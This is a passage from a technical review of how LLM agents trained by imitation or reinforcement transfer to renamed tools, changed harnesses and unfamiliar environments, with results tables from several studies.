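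Stopping at the lowest validation loss could also hurt transfer. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), success often continued to improve after the loss started to rise, particularly on types of task the agents had not trained on. The researchers therefore trained for 10 epochs on the household tasks and 30 on SciWorld. Even so, a fine-tuned Ministral 3-8B completed 98.6% of household tasks of familiar types and only 34.4% of the others. This experiment changed the tasks and not the action names, but like the database curve, it suggests that an early checkpoint can be a poor choice for anything unfamiliar.

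Selecting checkpoints carefully by ordinary criteria may not gain much. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ways of choosing checkpoints for question-answering models. Two rules based on the models' answers beat validation loss by 0.71 and 0.85 points, but the study couldn't establish that they beat keeping the last checkpoint. If the same is true of agents, a developer loses little by using a rewritten test to choose between checkpoints with similar scores on the original test.

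### Many tools and few examples

The IR values provide another test of Gu and colleagues' view that many tools and few recordings encourage an agent to memorise names, which the score drops fit only in part. The table uses the paper's own counts of tools and recordings. (For AgentBench, it halves the paper's figures for recording length, which are double AgentTuning's, evidently because they include the environment's messages.)

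| Environment | Tools | Recordings | Recordings per tool | Actions per recording | IR of trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 26 | 2,120 | 82 | 19.9 | 2.65–7.69 |
| Weather tool | 19 | 311 | 16 | 5.5 | 0.91–1.69 |
| Household (AgentGym) | 13 | 2,420 | 186 | 13.3 | 1.13–4.37 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 810 | 101 | 5.7 | 1.11–1.80 |
| MAZE | 4 | 215 | 54 | 4.3 | 0.99–1.22 |
| Wordle | 1 | 955 | 955 | 4.2 | 0.97–0.99 |
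| Knowledge graph | 7 | 324 | 46 | 6.0 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Operating system | 3 | 195 | 65 | 3.9 | 1.38–3.90 |
| Database | 2 | 538 | 269 | 2.1 | 1.23–2.20 |
| Household (AgentBench) | 2 | 336 | 168 | 13.5 | 9.91–15.50 |
| Web shopping (AgentBench) | 2 | 351 | 176 | 3.7 | 0.93–1.00 |

SciWorld and Wordle fit the explanation well, but the weather tool and the knowledge graph don't. Nearly all the values for those two are close to 1, even though they have the fewest recordings per tool in the table. AgentBench's household task has only two "tools" and the strongest preference, but it is weak evidence for or against the explanation. Its "tools" are the two reply labels, and the agent also had to learn a whole set of household commands, which this test didn't rename.

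SciWorld also has more examples than it appears to, because its recordings are long. They contain about 1,600 actions per tool, compared with about 580 in BabyAI and 90 in the weather tool. Some of its 26 commands are surely rare, but on average the agents saw each name far more often than in environments where they developed little preference. Frequent repetition may therefore strengthen a preference for a name, though Wordle is a clear exception, with one label repeated about 4,000 times.

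Run length accounts for the AgentGym values better than the number of tools or the recordings per tool. The environments rank in almost the same order by the trained agents' average IR as by actions per recording, with SciWorld first, the household second and BabyAI third. The formula probably explains part of this, because it allows higher values in longer runs. It can't be the whole reason, since run length alone wouldn't turn the initial preference for the synonyms in SciWorld into one for the old names.

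Naming style may also matter, since the knowledge graph's function names, such as "get_relations", resemble the weather tool's. Gu and colleagues recommend splitting recordings that involve many tools into simpler ones that each focus on one tool. That might help, but their comparison only weakly supports it, because the environments differ in run length and naming style as well as in the number of tools.

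## Reinforcement-trained agents under changed conditions

The trained agents that Gu and colleagues tested with renamed actions had all learned by imitation. Agents trained by reinforcement might depend less on the old names, since they have no recordings to copy. But during training they receive a reward only when they use the accepted names, and some developers also subtract a little from the reward for every invalid action.

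### One training environment, five tests

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the AgentGym-RL software to train Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in one environment at a time. The five environments were WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld, BabyAI and SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions with a search engine. They then tested each agent in all five, with eight attempts per task and at most 20 turns.

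Within a single environment, training on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones, except in search. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training on easy tasks alone raised that model's score on hard shopping tasks from 17.4 to 77.5 and on hard household tasks from 21.4 to 89.7, but on hard search questions only from 10.4 to 21.1. They recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards, though this order gave the best overall score in only five of their ten comparisons. These results don't test the agent on anything very unfamiliar, because easy and hard tasks share one interface and a split by success rate probably leaves the same kinds of task in both groups.

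The next table shows what happened to the 7B model in other environments. Scores in the training environment are in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
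| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the held-in environment and 3.4 in the held-out ones. For the 3B model, the figures were 50.7 and 3.3.

Even the 3.4-point gain is uneven. Agents trained elsewhere gained an average of 10.6 points in BabyAI, but only 1.7 across the other 16 combinations. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn, so agents don't need to know its commands beforehand. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", and agents trained elsewhere lost an average of 1.4 points there. Xi and colleagues say that skills transfer poorly to ALFWorld because of its strict checking and sparse feedback, and easily to BabyAI because it requires little background knowledge. The table doesn't show how much of the BabyAI gain comes from this and how much from the list of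 valid actions.

The largest held-out gain, in WebShop after training in SearchQA, plausibly came from a learned search skill. The untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained agent picked out the key terms and found the right product. Both environments also have an action called "search", so familiarity with the name could have contributed to the gain. The name alone can't have contributed much, because training in WebShop added only 2 points in SearchQA.

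The most striking failure is the drop in WebShop from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute it to the agent's reliance on BabyAI's action list, without which it couldn't choose valid actions. That would be a different kind of dependence on the interface from memorising names. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, which this explanation doesn't predict.

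In a small experiment, students tested the idea by training the 3B model in BabyAI with and without the list. The model gained about 5 points in BabyAI either way, and both versions completed about 1% of the household tasks, as the untrained model had. That counts slightly against the explanation, but a model that already fails nearly every household task has little room to get worse, and the students tested neither the 7B model nor WebShop, where the collapse occurred.

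### Adding more environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. After the second round of training, the score in the first environment fell by only 2 points on average. The largest drop was 9 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. Such small losses help a developer who wants to add environments one by one.

Training in the first environment did not make the second easier to learn, though. Xi and colleagues write that the second score matches or exceeds what training in that environment alone achieves, but it did so in only 5 of the 20 pairs and was 2.3 points lower on average.

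Training in a second environment also did little for performance in unfamiliar ones. Agents trained in two environments scored an average of 3.8 points above the untrained model in the other three, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. The order of training sometimes mattered. Agents scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order. BabyAI training again tended to lower WebShop scores. It cut the TextCraft agent's score from 38.3 to 23.0, but an agent that had already trained in WebShop kept almost the same score.

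Training in all five environments in turn gave results close to training on a random mixture of them. Both methods are sensible ways to train one agent for five known environments, but neither experiment tested the agent in a sixth, so the good scores are all held-in scores.

### Which environments transfer best

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), a group at Meta and not the AgentBench group, studied which training environments least harm performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The model succeeded too rarely in SciWorld to learn from reward, so they first fine-tuned it on expert SciWorld solutions and some of its own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates from that starting point.

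| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, by 4.4 points on average, whereas Xi and colleagues had found a small average gain. The two studies used different models, but the models' earlier training may matter more. The Llama model had already been trained to act in three of the four environments. The Qwen models had not, so part of their held-out gain may have come from learning how to reply as an agent at all, the same problem that arises when a baseline fails on format.

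Training on SciWorld or Sokoban did the least harm to performance in other environments, and training on ALFWorld did the most. Liu and colleagues connect this to how much text the agent has to read at each step of training and how much planning the training task needs. The text averaged 1,572 characters per step in ALFWorld and about 2,900 to 3,100 in the others. They measure planning by the length of a run, counting every failed run as 50 steps. Similar wording seems to matter less. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld far more than it resembles Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but the agent trained on Sokoban scored 3 points higher on SciWorld than the agent trained on ALFWorld.

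Four environments are too few to establish such a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The planning measure is also weak. It counts failures as 50, so the scores of 42.0 for ALFWorld and 43.5 for SciWorld largely reflect how often the starting model failed. The agents that transferred best in the table had also gained less from their training than the ALFWorld agent. To rule out these smaller gains as the cause, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, and report that it still ranked above the WebShop agent. The raw scores are less clear, because in the two environments where neither agent had trained, the Sokoban agent led by half a point in ALFWorld and trailed by 4 points in SciWorld after the longer training.

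Their better evidence comes from an experiment that added irrelevant sentences to the observations during training, such as a remark about a dusty jar in the household or an advertisement in the shop. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Scores in other environments were higher than after training on the original text in 11 of 15 cases, and by 2.8 points on average over all 15. So the text an agent reads during training affects its performance elsewhere, though 14 of the 15 scores stayed below the starting model's.

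Training without a written thought before each action made a larger difference. The household agent still reached 73% in ALFWorld, but it scored 1.0% in WebShop instead of 30.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent acting without thoughts picks up shallow habits that work in only one environment. They also left the thoughts out of the test, so some of the loss may have come from testing without them.

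In all these experiments, a new environment changes the action names, observations, rules and tasks at once, so a low held-out score can't show which of these changes caused the agent to fail.

### One household, three levels of help

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, kept ALFWorld's household environment and varied other parts of the setup separately. They turned its commands into function calls, so that "go to drawer 1" became Go(receptacle="drawer 1"), and built three harnesses that differ in how much information they give the agent.

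| Help | Description of each tool | Added at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Low | one line | nothing |
| Middle | one line | names of the tools usable at the moment |
| High | what it requires and what it is for | those names, and the object the agent is carrying |

Kim and colleagues point out that most published training studies on ALFWorld go beyond even the highest level. The harness in these studies lists every complete action possible at that moment, and the studies rarely mention this as an assumption. For example, Liu and colleagues' household prompt lists more than thirty actions in one kitchen, from "go to cabinet 1" to "look". The agent can copy any entry, and the environment will accept it. To produce such a list, the harness needs access to the simulator's internal state, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have.

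More help of this kind raised scores substantially, even though the task and tools stayed the same. GPT-5 mini, with no training on these tasks, completed 28.1% of them with low help, 31.0% with middle help and 68.3% with high help. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B completed 7.4%, 16.1% and 29.0% at the same three levels. A household score therefore means little without a description of the harness.

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B at each level of help. They used GRPO and GiGPO, a variant that also gives credit to individual steps. GRPO assigns every action in attempt $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. GiGPO uses

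$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega A^{\text{step}}_{i,t},$$

where the second term compares what followed from the action at step $t$ with what followed when the agent acted from the same state at other times, and $\omega$ sets its weight. A run earned 10 for success and lost 0.1 for each invalid action. Training lasted 500 rounds with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 64,000 attempts per agent. The test had 274 tasks, about half of them in unfamiliar rooms.

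Agents that got more help during training mostly performed better. The 7B model trained with GRPO reached 55.6% with the low level of help and 77.9% with the high level. With GiGPO, the scores varied less, ranging from 81.0% to 86.9%.

When the GRPO agent trained with low help received high help only in the test, it scored 55.4%, no better than without the high help. It failed every task that involves examining an object under a lamp, including the CD task, although the untrained model solved 18% of them. It still failed all of them when its prompt included the high-help description, which states that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes the task. Although it had not been trained by imitation, the agent had evidently learned a routine that the instructions no longer influenced.

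Further training can partly repair this. The 3B model trained with GiGPO at the low level of help scored 67.6% when given high help at test time, and 75.9% after another 100 rounds of training with high help. Training with high help from the start gave 82.1%.

### Renamed and regrouped tools

The same agents then faced two changed versions of the tools. The household, its rules and the tasks stayed as they were.

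| Version | How to go to drawer 1 |
|---|---|
| Original, 13 tools | Go(receptacle="drawer 1") |
| Renamed, 13 tools | NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1") |
| Regrouped, 5 tools | ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1") |

In the regrouped version, one tool covers going to, opening and closing a piece of furniture, and the agent must specify which action to take. The prompt describes the new tools, and the harness rejects calls in the old form. Each cell below gives the success rate before and after training, except in the last column, which uses these rates to calculate the surviving share of the training gain, first for the renamed tools and then for the regrouped ones.

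| Model, algorithm | Help | Original | Renamed | Regrouped | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | low | 7.4 → 55.6 | 7.9 → 54.3 | 13.5 → 2.7 | 96% / negative |
| 7B, GRPO | middle | 16.1 → 76.2 | 30.3 → 78.2 | 26.6 → 63.6 | 80% / 62% |
| 7B, GRPO | high | 29.0 → 77.9 | 26.3 → 74.8 | 35.8 → 53.0 | 99% / 35% |
| 7B, GiGPO | low | 7.4 → 81.0 | 7.9 → 74.9 | 13.5 → 33.2 | 91% / 27% |
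| 7B, GiGPO | middle | 16.1 → 83.0 | 30.3 → 83.0 | 26.6 → 37.8 | 79% / 17% |
| 7B, GiGPO | high | 29.0 → 86.9 | 26.3 → 82.5 | 35.8 → 69.6 | 97% / 58% |
| 3B, GRPO | low | 1.3 → 56.0 | 7.2 → 19.7 | 5.4 → 5.2 | 23% / 0% |
| 3B, GRPO | middle | 3.3 → 61.7 | 16.5 → 53.2 | 5.2 → 24.3 | 63% / 33% |
| 3B, GRPO | high | 13.9 → 69.7 | 16.8 → 65.6 | 14.6 → 60.9 | 87% / 83% |
| 3B, GiGPO | low | 1.3 → 65.6 | 7.2 → 63.4 | 5.4 → 30.8 | 87% / 40% |
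| 3B, GiGPO | middle | 3.3 → 83.2 | 16.5 → 76.4 | 5.2 → 56.4 | 75% / 64% |
| 3B, GiGPO | high | 13.9 → 82.1 | 16.8 → 80.0 | 14.6 → 71.0 | 93% / 83% |

Ten of these twelve agents kept at least three quarters of their gain after renaming. The other two were 3B agents trained with GRPO, one of which lost most of its gain. No 7B agent lost more than about 6 points. Where a 7B agent kept only about 80% of its gain, it scored as well as before or better, and its gain shrank only because the untrained model improved with the new names.

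When the tools were regrouped, however, the 7B agent trained with GRPO and low help fell to 2.7%, well below the untrained model. The untrained 7B model did better with the regrouped tools than with the originals at every level of help, so the drop came from the training and not from harder tools.

Kim and colleagues found that 81.2% of the 7B GiGPO agents' calls had an invalid format with low help, and 75.1% did with middle help. Their printed examples include GoTo("countertop 1"), GoToLocation("shelf 1") and navigate_to("countertop 1"), which match neither the trained call nor the new one. Agents trained by imitation had often repeated the exact old names, but the GiGPO agents seem to have kept a more general habit of writing a verb as the tool and an object as its argument, which does not work in the regrouped format. With high help, 95.7% of the calls had a valid format, but about a third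 of those were impossible at that moment, as taking an object out of a closed drawer would be.

Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that training with an informative harness makes an agent robust to changed tools. That may be right, but each agent had the same level of help in the test as in training. At the middle and high levels, the harness repeats the names of the usable tools at every step, including the new names after a change, so some of the robustness could come from this reminder rather than from training. Testing an agent trained with low help on the regrouped tools with high help would separate the two effects, but Kim and colleagues ran that combination of help levels only with the original tools.

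Their smaller WebShop experiment is less ambiguous because the harness lists the valid actions at both levels of help. The high level adds only a line showing the options selected so far. When five specialised tools replaced "Click", the 3B GiGPO agent with low help fell from 54.7% to 33.5%, and the one with high help fell from 65.3% to 61.9%. The extra line doesn't mention tool names, so a reminder of the names can't explain the difference.

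Chance might explain some of it. Kim and colleagues average over three seeds, but for one household agent the three results have a standard deviation of 0.0, which suggests that they repeated only the test, not the training. Two training runs with identical settings can produce quite different agents. That may be why, with regrouped tools, the 7B model did better with middle help than with high help under GRPO, but much worse under GiGPO. The overall advantage of more help is large enough to take seriously, but the results in any single row are too uncertain to rely on.

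### New tasks with the same tools

Kim and colleagues also trained agents on some types of household task and tested them on the rest, with the original tools. In the hardest version, the agent practised only tasks such as "put two pencils in the drawer". The table shows the 7B model's results on the other five types before and after this GiGPO training.

| Task type | Low help | High help |
|---|---|---|
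| Put one object somewhere | 19.8 → 41.2 | 54.8 → 95.5 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18.3 → 17.2 | 18.3 → 93.5 |
| Clean an object and put it away | 0.6 → 15.5 | 26.4 → 54.0 |
| Heat an object and put it away | 3.4 → 3.4 | 35.9 → 56.4 |
| Cool an object and put it away | 2.9 → 0.0 | 24.6 → 51.4 |

Training on two-object tasks raised scores on the other task types by an average of about 6 points with low help and about 38 with high help. The untrained model had the same descriptions in its prompt, so the descriptions alone can't explain the 38-point gain. The agent seems to have learned to use them, which let it operate a lamp or a microwave even though its training tasks had never required either.

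A familiar interface isn't enough when a task needs steps the agent has never practised. When Kim and colleagues removed whole types of task from training, agents given little help mostly failed on those types, even though they had used the interface for thousands of runs. Xi and colleagues' household agents, by contrast, went from easy tasks to hard ones with almost no loss in performance, probably because both groups included heating, cooling and lamps.

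Training on the two-object tasks did not improve the 3B model, which had never solved one before training and so had no successes to learn from.

### The share of the interface

These experiments give a rough idea of which changes matter most. For the 7B model, renaming actions in the same household lowered performance by at most a few points, while a new environment removed nearly all of the gain. Action names alone are therefore unlikely to explain most of what Xi and colleagues observed. Different goals, rules and observations must matter more, and the tests with new household tasks support this. But regrouping the tools also removed most or all of the gain for several agents, even though every task and rule stayed the same, so an interface change can do that much damage by itself if it alters more than names.

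Comparing two studies suggests that reinforcement may protect agents from depending on names, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. With synonyms in the household tasks, the two Gemma models that Gu and colleagues trained by imitation kept 15% and 28% of their gains, while most of the reinforcement-trained agents in Kim and colleagues' study kept 75% or more. But the Gemma models made one pass through 2,420 recordings, while the Qwen agents had 64,000 attempts. The household commands were also everyday phrases in one study and function calls in the other. Agents trained by imitation coped well with renamed functions in the weather tool, so the style of the names may explain the difference just as well as the training method does.

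Neither Xi and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues trained a comparable agent by imitation. Liu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning but didn't rewrite an interface. They compared reinforcement learning after the imitation stage with reinforcement learning after only a short practice period in WebShop. The imitation stage reduced later losses in the environments it covered. After training in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 with the imitation stage and from 34.4 to 15.0 without it. The imitation data left out Sokoban, where the stage made losses larger. Training in WebShop cut the Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0 with the imitation stage and left it almost unchanged without it.

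*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) has the design closest to the missing test. It trains models on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tests them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead, while keeping the puzzle equally hard. Sokoban has only four commands, so even a clear result might not hold for a household environment with 13 or a laboratory environment with 26. Running the missing test in either one would require training two copies of the same model there, one by imitation and one by reinforcement, until they score about the same, and then renaming the actions for both.

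## Training methods that reduce dependence on one interface

An agent can rely on memorised wording only if that wording stays the same throughout training. Developers have therefore tried varying the reply format, the action names, the environments or the harness. An agent trained this way usually scores lower on any single interface than one trained only on that interface, so the important measure is how much it improves on other interfaces.

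### Rewriting recordings as conversation

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, suspected that fixed formats hinder learning. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on ReAct recordings, the training loss (the prediction error) fell to about 0.04 on the format but stayed near 0.54 on the content. The format labels never change, so a low loss on them is expected and doesn't prove that the model learned less about the task. It does show that, after a while, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the format.

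Chen and colleagues took AgentTuning's recorded agent runs and a much larger collection of tool-use examples, and rewrote 90% of the data as ordinary conversation. In the rewritten data, the model's thought becomes a normal reply, and added user messages then ask for the tool and its arguments. The remaining 10% stayed in ReAct format, and 2,000 further examples explicitly request ReAct or JSON, so the model learns to use these formats when asked. They also added negative examples in which the user either wants a tool that isn't available or has tools available but only wants to talk. In both cases, the right response is a plain answer with no tool call.

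Chen and colleagues' method raised Llama-2-7B's average over five held-out tests to 41.7, from 38.2 under AgentTuning's method. They built one of the five tests, Agent-H, which checks for unnecessary tool calls. Their negative examples train the model to avoid such calls and account for the whole gain on Agent-H. The average gain on the other four tests is 3.1 points. Most of it probably comes from the conversational format, which by itself added 3.1 points on a tool-use test and 2.5 on HotpotQA.

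The conversations still contain the original action names, though, so separating the format from the task did not remove the dependence on those names. Agent-FLAN's score fell 29 points when the household commands changed slightly. In a SciWorld run shown by Fu and colleagues, it acted as it would in the household tasks, writing "go to" commands and looking for drawers and countertops, none of which exist there.

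### Replacing the names

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) trains function-calling models to rely less on the names of functions and parameters. The models choose from a list of described functions, mostly in a single step. During training, random strings replace the names in both the list and the correct answer, so only the descriptions show what each function does.

The same idea applied to the CD run might look like this, with invented strings:

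| Recorded action | After replacement |
|---|---|
| go to desk 1 | vek desk 1 |
| go to drawer 1 | vek drawer 1 |
| open drawer 1 | sorn drawer 1 |
| take cd 1 from drawer 1 | plim cd 1 from drawer 1 |
| go to desk 1 | vek desk 1 |
| use desklamp 1 | dax desklamp 1 |

The instructions also have to change to include a line such as "vek [place]: walk to a place", because the string has no meaning on its own. The goal and the thoughts stay in ordinary words. Each recording gets a new set of strings, because if "vek" meant walking in every recording, the model would memorise that meaning.

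Write $\rho$ for one random replacement, applied to the interface description, the actions and the history. Trajectory fine-tuning then maximises

$$J_{\rho}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,\tau)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid P, u, \rho(I), \rho(c_{t-1})) + \log \pi_\theta(\rho(a_t) \mid P, u, \rho(I), \rho(c_{t-1}), h_t) \Big].$$

A model that ignores the instructions can now only guess at the first action. Later in the run it needs them less, because it can copy names it has already used. The six actions in the CD run use four distinct names, so the model has to read the instructions for four actions and can copy the name for the other two.

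This removes little more than the shortcut of recalling "go to" from earlier recordings. The labels that mark a thought and an action stay the same, and the agent can keep its habit of writing a verb followed by an object. That habit caused problems for several of Kim and colleagues' agents when the household tools were regrouped. The agent can still learn to find the object and then the lamp, or that a lamp is usually on a desk. It also still never has to decide when it has finished.

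Lin and colleagues compared Hammer with xLAM, a family of models built from the same DeepSeek coding models and trained on the same 60,000 examples, but without masking. Averaged over four other benchmarks, the score for fully correct calls was 74.9 for the 7B Hammer model and 67.7 for xLAM. Hammer scored 26 points higher on Nexus Raven but 4 to 6 points lower on the two versions of API-Bank. Hammer also trained on 7,500 extra examples in which no function fits the request, so masking may not account for the whole gain.

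A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of masking. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for one epoch on the Seal-Tools dataset and varied the share of masked examples. Heavy masking slowed progress on Seal-Tools' own test but improved results on API-Bank. It is unclear whether longer training would eliminate the loss on the Seal-Tools test.

### Inventing environments

Changing names leaves the agent in the same household. Fu and colleagues went further and had GPT-4o invent the environments. For each one, the model received a short description of a person, such as their job and interests, and wrote a setting with places, objects, a task and a list of permitted actions. It then played both the game master and the player, as in a tabletop role-playing game. Each run had to contain at least two mistakes that the player later corrected. The model in training sees the mistakes as context,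 but the objective counts only the correct turns:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[a_t \text{ is correct}]\,\log \pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid I, c_{t-1}).$$

Without this filter, the model also learned to imitate the mistakes, and its success on household tasks fell from 48.5% to 29.9% in a version with 8,000 samples.

The table gives success rates for the 8B models. Bold scores are from environments the agent had trained in. PDDL is a set of planning puzzles, and Jericho is a set of text adventure games.

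| Environment | Test tasks | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AgentGym's agent | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 22.4 | **61.9** | **67.2** | 44.8 |
| BabyAI | 112 | 45.5 | **47.3** | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 90 | 7.8 | **18.9** | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| PDDL | 60 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Jericho | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

AgentRefine beat Agent-FLAN in all four environments that neither model had trained in. On HotpotQA, its answer exactly matched the correct one on 37.0% of 300 questions, compared with 24.6% for Agent-FLAN and 29.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average results, which inflates these numbers somewhat.

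The comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's general-purpose version, is much closer. Weighted by the number of tasks, AgentRefine averages 23.7% over the four held-out environments and the Instruct model 22.7%. At 70B the Instruct model scores higher in all four, with a weighted average of 46.1% against 32.6%. AgentRefine starts from the base model without Meta's later training, so the gap doesn't show that training on invented environments made it worse. But a developer who already has a good 70B Instruct model would have no reason to switch to AgentRefine.

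### What the generality costs

On the original household commands, AgentRefine scores 44.8%, which is 17 points below AgentGym's agent and 22 below Agent-FLAN, both of which trained on those commands. Across four small changes of wording, AgentRefine averages 50.4%, while AgentGym's agent drops to 37.5% and Agent-FLAN to 38.2%. If $p$ is the share of runs with changed wording, the expected score is $44.8 + 5.6p$ for AgentRefine and $61.9 - 24.4p$ for AgentGym's agent. These scores are equal at $p \approx 0.57$, and AgentRefine matches Agent-FLAN at about 0.65. An agent trained on the original commands is therefore the better choice unless a company expects changes like these in well over half of its runs.

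AgentRefine's shortfall on the original household tasks also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, it trailed AgentGym's agent by 17 points and Agent-FLAN by 22. At a temperature of 1, averaged over ten runs, it completed 60.1% of the tasks, compared with 64.3% for AgentGym's agent and 54.7% for Agent-FLAN. The added randomness may help AgentRefine break out of a repeated mistake.

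The agent's robustness to new wording more likely comes from the variety of the invented environments, or simply from the absence of household recordings to memorise, than from self-correction, which Fu and colleagues credit. In their ablation, they trained one agent on 8,000 samples with corrected mistakes and another on 8,000 without any. Both averaged about 49% over the four changes of wording. The corrections did seem to help in new environments, where success on the planning puzzles was 21.7% with them and 11.7% without, a difference of only six puzzles.

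Training in more environments doesn't always improve transfer. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes reinforcement fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B in 1,516 synthetic environments. The pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and stayed in that range, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The training reward kept rising, so the agent kept adapting to its training environments after it had stopped improving on the held-out tasks.

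Adding more training environments doesn't fix a quirk that all of them share. Every request in *LegoEnv*'s 1,516 environments asks the agent to change something, so the agent is never rewarded for declining. After supervised training in these environments, two weaker models lost 5 to 8 points on a test of recognising requests that no available function can serve.

### Changing the feedback

*Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) keeps the tools but changes what the environment returns after a mistake. It uses the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which has 84 tools in eight domains, and splits the 800 tasks equally between training and testing. If the agent tries to delete a file by its full path, the ordinary simulator returns an error that the file doesn't exist. The modified simulator returns a message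 that it accepts only file names. The agent also earns partial credit for each turn it gets right.

Training has four stages and raises Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.0% to 36.9%. The first stage rewards only well-formed replies and valid calls, whether or not they help with the task. It raises the score to 15.5%, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total gain. The second stage adds hints and partial credit on basic tasks, bringing the score to 25.8%, and the third adds harder tasks, bringing it to 32.0%. The last stage removes the hints so that training matches the test, and the score reaches 36.9%.

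Lu and colleagues report results on unfamiliar benchmarks for three other models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Starting model | BFCL multi-turn (trained on) | Web search | Memory | ACEBench agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5 → 28.3 | 1.0 → 15.0 | 15.9 → 18.1 | 1.7 → 4.2 |
| ToolACE-2 | 38.0 → 47.2 | 9.0 → 14.0 | 22.8 → 19.6 | 8.3 → 15.0 |
| watt-tool-8B | 35.7 → 54.3 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 13.3 → 19.4 | 2.5 → 7.5 |

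Eight of the nine held-out scores rose. The average gain across all nine was 4.7 points, compared with 16.9 on the familiar benchmark, so the transfer was real but modest. Lu and colleagues contrast this result with the "collapse" of xLAM-2, a model trained by imitation that scored 70.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and 5.0% on web search. But untrained Llama scored only 1.0% on web search, so xLAM-2's low score reflects the difficulty of that test more than the effect of imitation.

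A later replication found a smaller advantage for Environment Tuning over plain reinforcement learning. *SEAL* (2026) reports 37.0% for Environment Tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, almost exactly the original result, but 30.75% for plain reinforcement learning, compared with the 17.4% that Lu and colleagues measured. This reduces the advantage from 19.5 points to about 6, or 25 tasks out of 400, based on one training run per method. Much of the original advantage evidently came from a weak comparison run.

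*Environments as Scaffold* (2026) uses a stricter split for a related method with richer feedback. Its agents train on BFCL's file system and vehicle controls and are tested on stock trading and travel booking, so the test has new tools but keeps the benchmark's calling conventions.

### Training for several harnesses

Coding agents provide a natural test of transfer because developers run the same model in many harnesses. In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) converted 13 collections of recordings into a common schema that distinguishes tool calls, code, messages, text observations and web observations. A separate script for each harness, averaging about 77 lines, then translates the data into that harness's format.

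Song and colleagues convert data from the common schema into each harness's own format and fine-tune a separate model for each harness, because they think effective training requires matching the format. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0.4% to 20.2% in one harness (SWE-agent) and from 2.8% to 20.4% in another (OpenHands). The low starting scores suggest that part of the gain came from learning the format. The protocol makes it easy to match training to a new interface, which is useful in practice, but it does not make an agent independent of its interface.

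Their evidence on transfer comes from comparing the mixture with single collections:

| Test | Model | One collection | Score | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B | SWE-smith | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | Go-Browse | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| AgentBench, operating system | Qwen3-8B | AgentInstruct | 21.5 | 25.7 |
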